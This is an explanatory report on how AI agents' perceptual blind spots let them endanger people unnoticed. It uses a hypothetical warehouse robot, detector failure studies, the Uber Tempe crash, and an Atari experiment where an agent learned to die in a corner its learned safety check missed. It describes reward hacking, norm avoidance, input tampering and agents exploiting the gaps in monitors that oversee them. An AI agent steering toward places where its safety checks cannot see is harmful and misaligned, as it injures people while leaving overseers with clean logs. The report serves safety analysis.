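# Perceptual blind spots in AI agents: how they can lead to harm, and why tests that use the agent's own sensors can miss it

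## The scenario of an agent that places itself where it cannot detect people

A perceptual blind spot in an AI agent is a set of situations in which the agent's perception reliably misses something that matters, such as a person in its path. An agent is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car, or a software assistant. Every perception system makes mistakes, but when an agent can move, its movements determine which mistakes it encounters, so they can't be treated as noise that occurs at a steady rate. A safety rule that takes effect only when the agent detects a person does nothing where the agent fails to detect people. An agent that ends up working in such places can injure people even though its own records contain no violations of the rule.

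The problem is a kind of machine learning accident, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design. It is closely related to reward hacking, in which a learning agent increases its reward, the numerical score it is trained to raise, in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper gives the example of a robot rewarded for keeping an office free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds none, cover the messes with something opaque, or hide from people who could point out new ones. The textbook chapter *Social Impact* describes a delivery robot that hides so that nobody can give it new tasks. In these examples the robot benefits when it or other people fail to perceive something, and the result is a dirty office or an undelivered parcel. The scenario in this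 section differs because a person is standing where the agent cannot detect them.

This scenario is a thought experiment with invented numbers. A warehouse operator runs a mobile robot that carries bins from the shelves to a packing station. Human pickers work on the same floor, so the operator adds a rule that the robot must slow down when a person is within two metres. The robot receives a reward for each delivery, and a larger one if the delivery is quick. Its policy, the learned rule that turns its observations into actions, sets its route and speed. The robot can take most bins through either a bright main hall or a dim aisle, where pickers kneel to reach the low shelves and the robot's vision seldom recognises them. Over some weeks, the robot makes more and more of its trips down the dim aisle, passing the kneeling pickers at full speed.

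### From the warehouse floor to the log

During one pass through the aisle, a picker is kneeling a metre and a half from the robot's path. This is the ground truth, meaning what was really the case, established without the system under test. The robot's camera produces a dark, grainy image, which goes to the detector, the part of the perception system that reports whether a person is present. A typical detector gives each candidate object a label and a confidence score, and drops any candidate whose score falls below a threshold. The kneeling picker scores too low, so the detector returns an empty list of people. This error, in which a person is present but the detector does not report one, is called a miss.

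The safety check, the component that can block or change a dangerous action, then reads the list of detections. The list contains nobody within two metres, so the check passes the policy's chosen speed to the wheels unchanged. The log records the time, the robot's position and speed, the detections, and whether the safety check stepped in. In the morning, the overseer (whoever judges, corrects or stops the agent) reads the log and finds no violation.

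There was none, as far as the software is concerned. The operator's rule was about people, but the rule in the code is "slow down when the detector reports a person within two metres". Nor is this a quirk of an invented robot. Guidance on monitoring robots that share a workspace with people, the University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, lists among its requirements a criterion for safety decisions based on "detected proximity". It is hard to see what else a designer could write, since software has no access to proximity except through some form of detection. The gap between the two rules matters only when the detector is wrong, and then it matters in an awkward way:

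| Within two metres | Detector's report | Robot's speed | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picker | Person | Slow | Safety check stepped in |
| A picker | Nothing | Full | No person, no intervention |
| Nobody | Nothing | Full | No person, no intervention |
| Nobody | Person | Slow | Safety check stepped in |

The log has the same entry for a missed picker as for an empty aisle, so an overseer can only tell them apart using whatever else the log holds. In the 2016 post *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano imagines a judge who reads a transcript of an agent's observations and actions. The judge should mark the transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations we have a right to expect it to handle. If the warehouse log keeps the camera images, a patient judge might spot the picker whom the detector missed. If it keeps only the list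 of detections, the judge would see a robot driving at a sensible speed through an empty aisle and conclude that it had made a good decision.

A detector's recall is the share of real cases that it reports. Suppose that a picker comes within two metres of the robot 1,000 times a week, 900 times in the main hall, where recall is 99%, and 100 times in the dim aisle, where it is 30%. The detector reports 921 of these encounters and misses 79. If the robot then changes its routes so that half of the 1,000 encounters happen in the aisle, the same detector reports 645 and misses 355. Logged slowdowns fall from 921 to 645, and an overseer without ground truth could easily conclude that the robot has learned to keep clear of people.

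### Four conditions

The scenario can occur only if a blind spot exists, the agent can reach it, going there helps the agent do its task, and the safety check relies on the same perception.

A detector without a blind spot still misses people, but at the same rate in every situation. If recall were 99% in every aisle and for every posture, the robot would pass one picker in a hundred at full speed. That rate may well be unacceptable, but the robot's choice of route could not change it.

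An agent that drives into an unlit aisle can cause harm only if a picker is there too. A blind spot can also be an angle of approach, or come from a tall load that hides the floor ahead. A fence, a fixed track or a rule that keeps pickers out of the aisle would prevent the agent from meeting a picker there. The detector's weakness would remain, however, and could cause harm if someone later rearranged the shelves.

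The robot's expected delay per trip is *p* × *r* × *d*, where *p* is the chance that a picker is within two metres at some point on the trip, *r* is the recall on that route and *d* is the delay that a slowdown causes. If a picker is nearby on half of all trips and a slowdown adds 20 seconds, the expected delay is 9.9 seconds in the main hall and 3 seconds in the dim aisle. If the routes otherwise take equally long, the aisle is about seven seconds faster on average and so serves the task better.

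Lowering *p* and lowering *r* reduce the expected delay in the same way. Suppose a well-lit back corridor has a picker nearby on only 15% of trips. Its expected delay is also about 3 seconds, so a robot rewarded for speed has no reason to prefer it to the aisle. But the chance of passing a picker at full speed, *p* × (1 − *r*), is roughly one trip in 670 for the corridor and one in three for the aisle. The operator hoped that losing time by slowing down would teach the robot to avoid people, but the robot can save just as much time by avoiding detections.

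Raising the penalty for each detection makes this worse, because it increases the aisle's advantage. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, considers a penalty for forbidden actions in general that grows as the chance of detection shrinks, so that an action the agent knows to be forbidden never benefits it on average. He finds that an agent unsure whether an action is forbidden would still lean towards actions whose faults are hard to detect. The scheme also needs a chance of detection above zero, so the robot would never be penalized in an aisle where recall is zero, however large the penalty.

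If the aisle offers no advantage, for example because a fixed speed limit applies there whether or not anyone is present, the robot uses it only as often as its deliveries require. Someone may still get hurt, because a blind spot the robot can reach and a safety check with the same blind spot are enough for an injury to happen. An advantage makes repeated injuries more likely because it leads the robot to use the aisle more often.

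The remaining problem is that the safety check depends on the same perception. A check that does not require the detector to recognise a person can stop the robot in the dim aisle as well as anywhere else. The trade publication The Robot Report describes such a design for robot workcells, under the slogan "human until proven otherwise". The system treats any observed object big enough to contain a human as a human, unless staff labelled it as a workpiece when they set up the cell. It would treat a kneeling picker as a human, but also a pallet, so on a warehouse floor full of changing loads the robot might spend much of its day moving very slowly. The design also still relies on the sensors to observe people. The Robot Report mentions a worker who reaches an arm into a space that none of the sensors can observe at that moment.

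### Chance, training and choice

A robot can arrive in the dim aisle in three ways, and on the floor they look alike.

A robot may end up where it cannot detect people by chance. For example, the operator might move the best-selling goods to the low shelves, so that the shortest path now runs past them, even though nothing about the robot has changed. It is hard to tell the cause from the failure alone. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that in laser-based sensors, a hostile laser pulse and an unfortunate reflection can trigger the same perceptual failure.

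Alternatively, training may have rewarded the turn into the aisle. Training tries out variations in the policy and strengthens those that score better. Trips down the aisle finish about seven seconds sooner, so the policy comes to choose the aisle more often. It needs only a learned link between that turning and a quick delivery, and need not represent people, darkness or the detector. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) derives a similar result for AI agents that cheat on tasks, where a penalty on detected cheating can replace open cheating with concealed cheating. This kind of selection doesn't require the agent to plan. How readily training finds such gaps in practice is an empirical question that this report addresses later.

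The remaining possibility is that the robot chooses the aisle deliberately. It has a model of its own detector, predicts that the detector will not report the pickers in the aisle, and takes the aisle for that reason. Only this case requires intent, and only in the thin sense that the robot represents the gap in its detection and uses it as a means. A planner that includes its own detector in its forecast of delays, and picks the route with the shortest forecast delay, selects the aisle because of the misses, even if artificial agents cannot have insincere or instrumental intentions, as Alcaraz (2026) holds in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. Deliberate choice of this kind is still some way off for physical robots. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes as a long-term goal a robot that selects what to inspect as part of a wider plan, so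 chance and training are the likelier explanations in warehouses today.

The three cases differ in how the robot would respond to a repair. Suppose an engineer fixes the lights and recall in the aisle rises to 99%. A robot that was there by chance keeps coming, because the goods are there. A robot with a trained habit also keeps coming, until further training gradually removes the habit. A robot that chose the aisle because it missed people there stops coming as soon as it learns of the repair.

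The agent's conduct can also be judged without settling its motive. Alcaraz studies norm avoidance, in which an agent formally keeps a rule while getting round its purpose. His everyday example is the rise in dog adoptions during the COVID-19 lockdowns, which commentators put down partly to people who wanted a permitted reason to go outside. Someone who already owned a dog could take the same walk without avoiding the norm. His formal definition depends largely on whether the agent itself or an outside cause made the rule inapplicable, and whether an available path would have let the agent reach its goal while complying in full. By that standard, there are grounds to suspect norm avoidance when a robot leaves a usable main hall for the dim aisle, even if its policy does not represent pickers. The definition doesn't fit this case perfectly, because the exceptions in Alcaraz's examples are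 part of the rules, as the dog-walking exemption was, and nobody wrote an exception for kneeling pickers.

### Using a blind spot and making one

So far the robot has only used an existing weakness. It could also create one by smearing its lens or parking a pallet in front of a fixed camera. This is input tampering, in which an agent changes what a sensor or reward calculation receives without changing the facts it is meant to report. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple example in which a box displays a number and a camera reads it. The agent's past rewards have matched both the display and the reading. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent could put a piece of paper between the box and the camera, so that the camera reads something other than what the box displays.

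Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot tampers when it disables its vision or covers a mess. The warehouse robot in the dim aisle does not tamper, but its reward is still misleading. In their 2017 paper *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues cover such cases by including systematic sensory errors among the things that can corrupt an agent's reward. Tampering involves an act aimed at a sensor or its view, so it leaves evidence for an inspector, such as a smeared lens or a misplaced pallet. Driving down an aisle is part of the warehouse robot's normal work, so an inspector would see nothing unusual in it.

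A robot's ordinary work is hard to distinguish from tampering with its own input because the robot carries its sensors with it, so almost anything it does changes what they receive. For example, a tall stack of bins can block the forward camera. Stacking them high is ordinary work if the order called for it, but it is tampering if the robot does it because the detector then reports fewer people, and the load looks the same in both cases.

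## How a vision system comes to miss a person

The detector in the warehouse scenario missed a picker who was kneeling in poor light. Many other things can cause a miss, because several steps must succeed before a safety check can act on a person's presence. The person must be inside the camera's field of view, not too well hidden, and close enough and well enough lit for the image to hold usable detail. The detector must then recognise a human body in whatever position it is in, with a score above the threshold. Most systems also include a tracker, a program that links detections from successive images into one moving object. This program can lose a person whom the detector found a moment earlier.

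### Out of view or hidden

A camera at height *H*, whose view ends at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, covers the floor only beyond a distance of *H* / tan *θ*. If the camera is 1.2 metres up and its view ends 30 degrees below the horizontal, the floor comes into view about 2.1 metres away. Someone closer than that may still be partly visible, but a person of height *h*, if shorter than *H*, is completely out of view within a distance of (*H* − *h*) / tan *θ*. For this camera, a child 0.8 metres tall is out of view within about 0.7 metres. A worker who lies down to reach under a shelf, with a body about 0.3 metres high, is out of view within about 1.6 metres, which is most of the two-metre zone in the warehouse operator's rule.

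These distances assume that the robot stays level. If it tips back by 5 degrees as it speeds up, its view ends only 25 degrees below the horizontal and it loses sight of another half metre of floor. A view can also be too narrow for things further away. The humanoid robot in *HERO* (2026) fetches objects using a camera on its own body. A stapler 1.28 metres away was outside the camera's view, and the robot had to walk to within about 0.6 metres before it could detect the stapler.

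People who are only partly in view are harder to detect, especially when the lower body is hidden. At one metre, the camera in the example captures nothing lower than about 0.6 metres above the floor, so a standing adult appears without lower legs. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with labels showing which body parts were hidden. A hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, a hidden shoulder, elbow or wrist by 12.2, and a hidden eye, ear or nose by 4.7. People with a hidden ankle often have a hidden knee too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hiding a single body part. On a street, the lower body is typically hidden by a parked car, and in a warehouse a loaded pallet would hide it.

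Designers can reduce the problem by placing cameras well. *Legs Over Arms* (2026), a study of how robots can predict where people will walk, used a 360-degree camera 0.85 metres above the ground, about half an adult's height, which reduced the distortion of people close to the robot. The paper suggests that a ring of fisheye lenses could keep more of the vertical view, so legs stay visible near corners and obstacles.

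### Distance, darkness and dirt

A person also has to fill enough pixels. *HEROIC* (2026), which describes a system for teams of search robots, gives the greatest distance at which a detector can pick out a target as

*R* = *f* × *v* × *h* / *p*

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *h* is the target's height, *v* is the share of it that is visible and *p* is the smallest height in pixels that the detector needs. With a focal length of 244 pixels and a minimum of 30, the limit is 13.8 metres for a standing person, 7.6 metres for a person 55% visible in rubble, and 4.2 metres for one 30% visible. The minimum comes from 64,000 detections that the researchers matched to ground truth. Below 20 pixels, a second model that screens out false detections did no better than chance, and by 30 pixels it was reliable.

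By the same formula, a kneeling picker 1.1 metres tall would become too small at about 9 metres. That leaves a slow warehouse robot plenty of room to stop, but a car at 20 metres per second covers 9 metres in under half a second. A sharper camera extends this range in proportion to its focal length in pixels.

Darkness removes detail at any distance. The mobile robot in *OA-NBV* (2026) chooses viewpoints from which to examine people, for example in search and rescue. In outdoor trials, its person detector occasionally failed in darker conditions, and the rest of the system then could not run. Darkness also weakens pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect a person ahead. The technology cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads, according to Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research that Claims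 Journal described in *IIHS* (2025). Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three car models from 2023 while varying the road lighting and the pedestrian's clothing. Reflective strips, which help human drivers notice pedestrians, made some of the braking systems perform worse, according to Automotive Dive. Many warehouse workers wear such strips for safety.

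A smear of dirt on the lens covers the same part of the image wherever the robot goes. If a robot and a person are on course to collide, each moving in a straight line at a steady speed, the person stays at the same bearing from the robot. A smear that hides the person at the start may therefore keep hiding them until they are close enough to appear larger than the smear.

### Familiar objects from unfamiliar angles

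A vision system can misidentify even a large, well-lit and unobstructed object if it appears at an unfamiliar angle. Alcorn, Li and colleagues showed this in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), using 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. They placed each object at random positions and rotations before a virtual camera and gave the images to Inception-v3, a Google network that assigns each image one of 1,000 labels. The network mislabelled 97% of these images. Poor rendering was not the cause, because the network labelled 83% of the rendered images correctly when the objects were shown in ordinary views, compared with 77% of real photographs in a standard test. Rotating an object by only 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to change a correct label to a wrong one.

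Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, two other classifiers trained on the same photographs also misclassified more than 99%, and YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, misclassified 75.5%. Replacing one network with another may therefore leave much of a blind spot in place. However, the 97% figure overstates the practical danger, because many random poses, such as upside-down buses, rarely appear in front of a street camera.

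Four years later, *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) tested 38 newer networks on 17 rotated objects. Accuracy was 14.5 to 45.5 points lower than on upright objects, and it was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees. The network with the smallest drop had been trained on 300 million images. On videos that people had filmed while walking around real objects, accuracy fell by only 5.2 points on average, and it barely fell for four networks with very large training sets.

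More training data had thus removed much of the weakness by 2022, at least for objects in plain view. But Abbas and Deny also found that when they both rotated and rescaled an object, the chance of a correct answer was roughly the product of the chances for each change alone. For example, a network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 80% on small ones would be right about 64% of the time on small, rotated ones. Neither experiment tested the recognition of people, and all of these networks are now old.

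Recent robot control models are still sensitive to camera viewpoint. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved the cameras of two such models in a simulated benchmark of tasks with objects. One model's success rate was 85.2% with small shifts of the main camera and 46.2% with large shifts, and the other's fell from 92.4% to 45.0%. They also observed that moving the robot's wrist camera by 3 centimetres can halve the success rate.

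Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, switched off the robot's wrist camera so that it had to rely on the camera they moved. The success rate of a policy trained with a fixed camera fell from 91.1% to 16.8%. Training on pairs of images that show the same moment from two positions raised success with moved cameras to 87.2%. On a real robot, with the camera in a position absent from the training data, the method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%. Designers can therefore repair much of this weakness if they expect the camera to move.

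General-purpose models that combine vision and language have a similar weakness. In *ProgressLM*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 14 of them a demonstration of a robot task, then asked them to judge from a single image how much of the task was complete. When the image came from a different camera position than the demonstration, the error score of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 14.6 to 20.5, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rose from 21.4 to 45.7. These three studies show that a network can depend heavily on the viewpoint from which it learned. None of them measured whether a network can detect a person, so they are only indirect evidence about a rule for stopping near people.

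*CrossVL* (Liu and Luo, 2026) compared detection from the ground with detection from drones at a height of 25 to 45 metres. A standard model scored 8.63 points lower on the aerial images, and the paper's training method cut the gap to 6.65 points. The score is an average over ten classes, including people, cars and traffic lights, so it doesn't show how well the model detected people.

*Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) uses lidar data on vehicles and pedestrians, recorded from cars, drones and four-legged robots. Lidar measures distances with laser light. The sensor tilts by less than 5 degrees on a car but can tilt by up to 20 degrees on a drone or walking robot. A low robot also views people from below. Simulating the tilt and correcting for the difference in height during training raised the accuracy of a detector trained on car data by about 12 points on both drones and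 walking robots.

### People who kneel, and people viewed from above

Direct measurements on people also show some high miss rates. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) tested a common detector, YOLOv8m-Pose, on videos of real pedestrians from raised, fixed cameras. It found 43% of the people in one street scene and 26% in another. In six trial images from a camera almost directly overhead, it found 9%. These people were just walking about, but they looked small as well as foreshortened, so viewpoint alone may not explain the result.

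Taiwo and Ekechi then placed simulated robots in the scenes, with a rule to stop when a person was within half a metre. With the best position estimates, the rule failed to trigger in 56.7% of the dangerous cases in one scene and 77.5% in the other. More of these failures came from people the detector missed than from errors in locating people. Because the simulated robots did not move, the figures count missed decisions to stop, not collisions.

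The closest evidence for the picker in the dim aisle comes from construction sites. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same workers in the same places, first standing and then in poses such as kneeling, squatting or bending over. Recall fell by about 17 points, from 55%. Crouching figures are also smaller in the image, but size explains only part of the loss. Among 130 clearly visible workers, the gap was 29 points at the original sizes, 18 when the researchers matched heights by shrinking the standing figures, and 25 when they matched them by enlarging the crouching ones.

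The experiment has weaknesses. The detector's final training used only 200 images, and replacing the computer models of the workers changed its recall as much as changing their posture did. A second detector, without that training, also lost about 15 points of recall across all 968 workers, but its results for the smaller group were inconclusive.

Agarwal and colleagues, who work for a company whose robots operate on solar construction sites, found that the way they collect training data is one likely reason kneeling is hard to recognise. Kneeling, squatting and bending made up about 2% of the examples in their collection, and less than 1% of those from their own sites. Their software estimates the position of each person's joints and discards examples where the estimate is too uncertain. Joints are hard to estimate when a body is folded, and by four different measures, the filter kept folded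 poses at only 26% to 66% of the rate for other poses. The researchers had not checked by hand which poses the filter discarded, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the filter, which is meant to improve the data, appears to remove examples that a detector needs to learn to recognise kneeling people. The researchers recommend keeping an image for training the detector whenever it shows a person clearly, even if the joints are uncertain.

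Ordinary postures also affect the miss rate. Across the eight detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. People seen from the side, as someone crossing the road in front of a car usually is, had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away. The pattern held among people who appeared large in the image.

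### The confidence threshold

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also measured how many people a detector misses because of its confidence threshold, by applying four thresholds to the same detections. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed by YOLOv12-S, a small general-purpose detector, and Cascade R-CNN, a detector trained on pedestrians.

| Confidence threshold | YOLOv12-S | Cascade R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
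| 0 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 31.3% | 8.1% |
| 0.75 | 62.0% | 10.8% |

At the highest threshold, YOLOv12-S found about 94 of every 100 pedestrians and then discarded 56 of them. A higher threshold also affects some people more than others. For a pedestrian detector called CSP, the difference in miss rate between people seen from the side and people facing away grew from 5.8 percentage points at a threshold of zero to 13.6 at 0.75.

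Nobody runs a robot with a threshold of zero, because it would stop for every pallet and shadow that faintly resembled a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Agarwal and colleagues chose 0.45 for their experiment because it gave the best F1 score, a common measure that treats a missed person and a false alarm as equally bad. This is reasonable for comparing postures. On a working robot, however, a false alarm may only cause a delay of a few seconds, while a. missed person may lose a leg, so a threshold chosen this way would probably be too high.

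### Ten images in a row

A camera takes many images per second, so missing a person in one image may not matter. If each image were an independent trial, a detector with 90% recall on single images would miss the same person ten times in a row with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion encounters. *How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) models human detection as independent trials, so a detector with 90% recall needs an average of 1.1 images to find someone in its model.

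Misses in successive images are not independent when their cause persists. If a detector gets ten images of each person, and one person in ten stays in a posture it can't recognise, it will miss that person in all ten images. Its recall on single images will still be 90% if it detects everyone else.

Most real cases lie in between. Let *q* be the chance that the detector misses a person in one image after missing them in the previous one. The chance of ten misses in a row is then 0.1 × *q*⁹. If *q* is 50%, this happens about once in 5,000 encounters, and if *q* is 90%, about once in 26. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that we should expect misses to be linked across images, because lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector succeeds. It gives the tracker an extra variable for whether each object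 is currently detectable.

In the dim aisle of the warehouse scenario, the system detected the picker in 30% of whole encounters. If it had instead detected the picker in 30% of single images, and the misses had been independent, ten images would have been enough to find 97% of the pickers. The aisle is dangerous because it stays dark and the picker stays kneeling for the whole pass, so the misses are not independent.

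For the same reason, average recall is a poor guide to safety. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car with imperfect detection followed another vehicle. Collisions fell as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates made no further difference. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, therefore has to set a limit on how often sequences of errors occur. *The missing link*, a 2021 paper on safety cases for automated driving, adds that the relation between single errors and sequences can change with conditions such as rain.

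A tracker can bridge short gaps in detection by treating a person as still there. Taiwo and Ekechi's tracker did so for at most two missed images, or 0.8 seconds. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives a worked example in which a tracker stops tracking a stationary car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

Losing track of an object can cause harm even after the detector finds it again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car on a highway whose sensors lost the vehicle in front for more than 0.4 seconds. When that vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and began braking an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. The cars collided in 27.3% of the runs.

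### The Tempe crash

A lost tracking history contributed to a death on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car carried lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures during the trip. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Under Uber's limits on automatic braking, the car needed about 40 metres to stop.

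The software kept changing its classification of her, as the NTSB's timeline shows:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
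| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it could not detect that Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane. It treated any object classified as "other" as stationary. When the classification briefly stayed the same, the software could again use a few earlier positions, but it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributed this to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

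The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the software still calculated that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

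The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the perception failure, as the probable cause. Her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators. Uber had removed a further safeguard by switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's track history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

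## How training can steer an agent towards the cases its safety check misses

Uber's car encountered Elaine Herzberg by chance, and nothing suggests it had learned to seek out people its software would misread. But an agent that learns by trial and error can encounter cases its safety check misses far more often than it would by chance, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and an undetected danger doesn't lower the agent's score.

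Let *R* be the task reward for one trip, let *H* be 1 if the trip endangers a person and 0 if it does not, and let *k* be the penalty for endangering someone. The designer wants the policy that maximises

E[*R* − *kH*]

where E stands for the average over many trips. But the training software can't observe *H*. It can charge the penalty only when the detector fires, so let *D* be 1 when it does and 0 when it does not. Training then maximises

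E[*R* − *kHD*]

The training score is higher than the true value by *k* × E[*H*(1 − *D*)], which is the penalty multiplied by the rate of undetected danger. A policy can raise its score by endangering fewer people, but also by endangering the same number where the detector misses them. (The formula leaves out false alarms, which would cost the agent something in places where nobody is in danger.)

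Training can steer an agent towards the cases its safety check misses when the check's recall varies with something the agent controls. If recall were 99% everywhere, a penalty of 100 would average 99, and the designer could correct for that by raising *k* slightly.

### Three routes

Suppose the penalty is 100. A robot can take a detour, which earns 40 and endangers nobody, or a short route, which earns 50 and endangers a person. On the short route, it can approach the person from the front, where recall is 0.99, or from a blind angle, where recall is 0.05.

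| Route | Task reward | Average penalty charged | Training score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Short route, from the front | 50 | 99 | −49 | −50 |
| Short route, from the blind angle | 50 | 5 | 45 | −50 |

Training therefore favours the blind angle, although it is as dangerous as the frontal approach and much worse than the detour.

A standard test of the detector would do little to reveal this problem. If one approach angle in fifty is blind and the test covers all of them equally, average recall is still 97%. A designer who put that figure into the formula would expect the short route to score −47 and the robot to take the detour. But once the robot has learned to use only the blind angle, the same detector's recall over the robot's actual encounters is 5%. The risk to people depends on this lower figure, because it measures recall in the situations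 that the trained policy selects.

A larger penalty helps here, unlike in the warehouse scenario, because the robot has a safe detour. The short route earns more than the detour only where recall is below 10/*k*, which is 10% for a penalty of 100 and 1% for a penalty of 1,000. But a very large penalty makes even rare false alarms matter. With a penalty of 1,000, a false alarm on one trip in a hundred lowers the average reward by 10 points, which equals the difference in task reward between the two routes.

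### A learned safety check in three video games

Experiments on Atari games give the clearest demonstration that training can find such gaps. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried to have an agent learn a task without causing a single catastrophe. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. Each block replaced the action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, with a threshold set so that it would block too much rather than too little. This network took over as the safety check for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

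The researchers chose an event in each of three Atari games to treat as a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the network in place, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

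Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than on the second, which takes a long time to master. An early version of the network blocked the usual way of dying for points, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, they rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. Saunders and colleagues presume that the network failed to recognise the danger because this position looks different from the others. In the notation above, *H* is a death, *D* is a block by the network, and the corner is the blind angle.

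The safety-check network had also failed earlier in the run, when deaths spiked several times. The agent's score was low during those spikes, so training would not have reinforced whatever caused them, and the agent moved past them. In the corner, dying raised the score, so the agent learned to use the network's failure there and kept dying.

The researchers then reviewed the 20,000 frames from which the network had learned, spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels, and trained it again.

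| Safety check in Road Runner | Deaths per frame | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early network | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Network with corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

Since so little work cut deaths by a factor of 20, much of the weakness evidently came from human mistakes in the training data. The corrected network still did not prevent every death. In preliminary experiments, agents had also found other weaknesses in an even earlier version of the network, so the corner was not an isolated case.

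In Pong, by contrast, the network trained on one agent's play also blocked every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The catastrophe in Pong depends on little more than the height of the paddle, and 120 labelled examples were enough for the network to learn it. The agents also had less to gain by getting past the check, because Pong's normal score gives no bonus for entering the zone. The earlier rewards had trained one agent to enter the zone, but not to find cases the network missed.

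Pong also shows why a check must keep working after the agent seems to have learned to avoid the zone. An agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter it about once every hundred episodes. When the researchers stopped all learning and removed the randomness from the agent's choices, the attempts stopped. They concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad the zone was. An agent that continues to learn will therefore still try forbidden actions occasionally, and each attempt is another chance to find one that the check does not block.

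The Road Runner experiment shows that ordinary trial and error is enough to lead an agent to the cases its safety check misses. The agent had no model of the safety network and no instruction to evade it. A robot would gather experience more slowly than a game agent, which can die thousands of times in an afternoon. At ten decisions per second, one robot would need 18 days to make 16 million decisions, though a fleet of robots that share a policy, or a simulator, would need much less time. The network in Road Runner had also learned to predict which actions lead to a death in a cartoon, not to pick out a human body in a camera image, and only the agent's own character was at risk.

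### Good test results, many catastrophes

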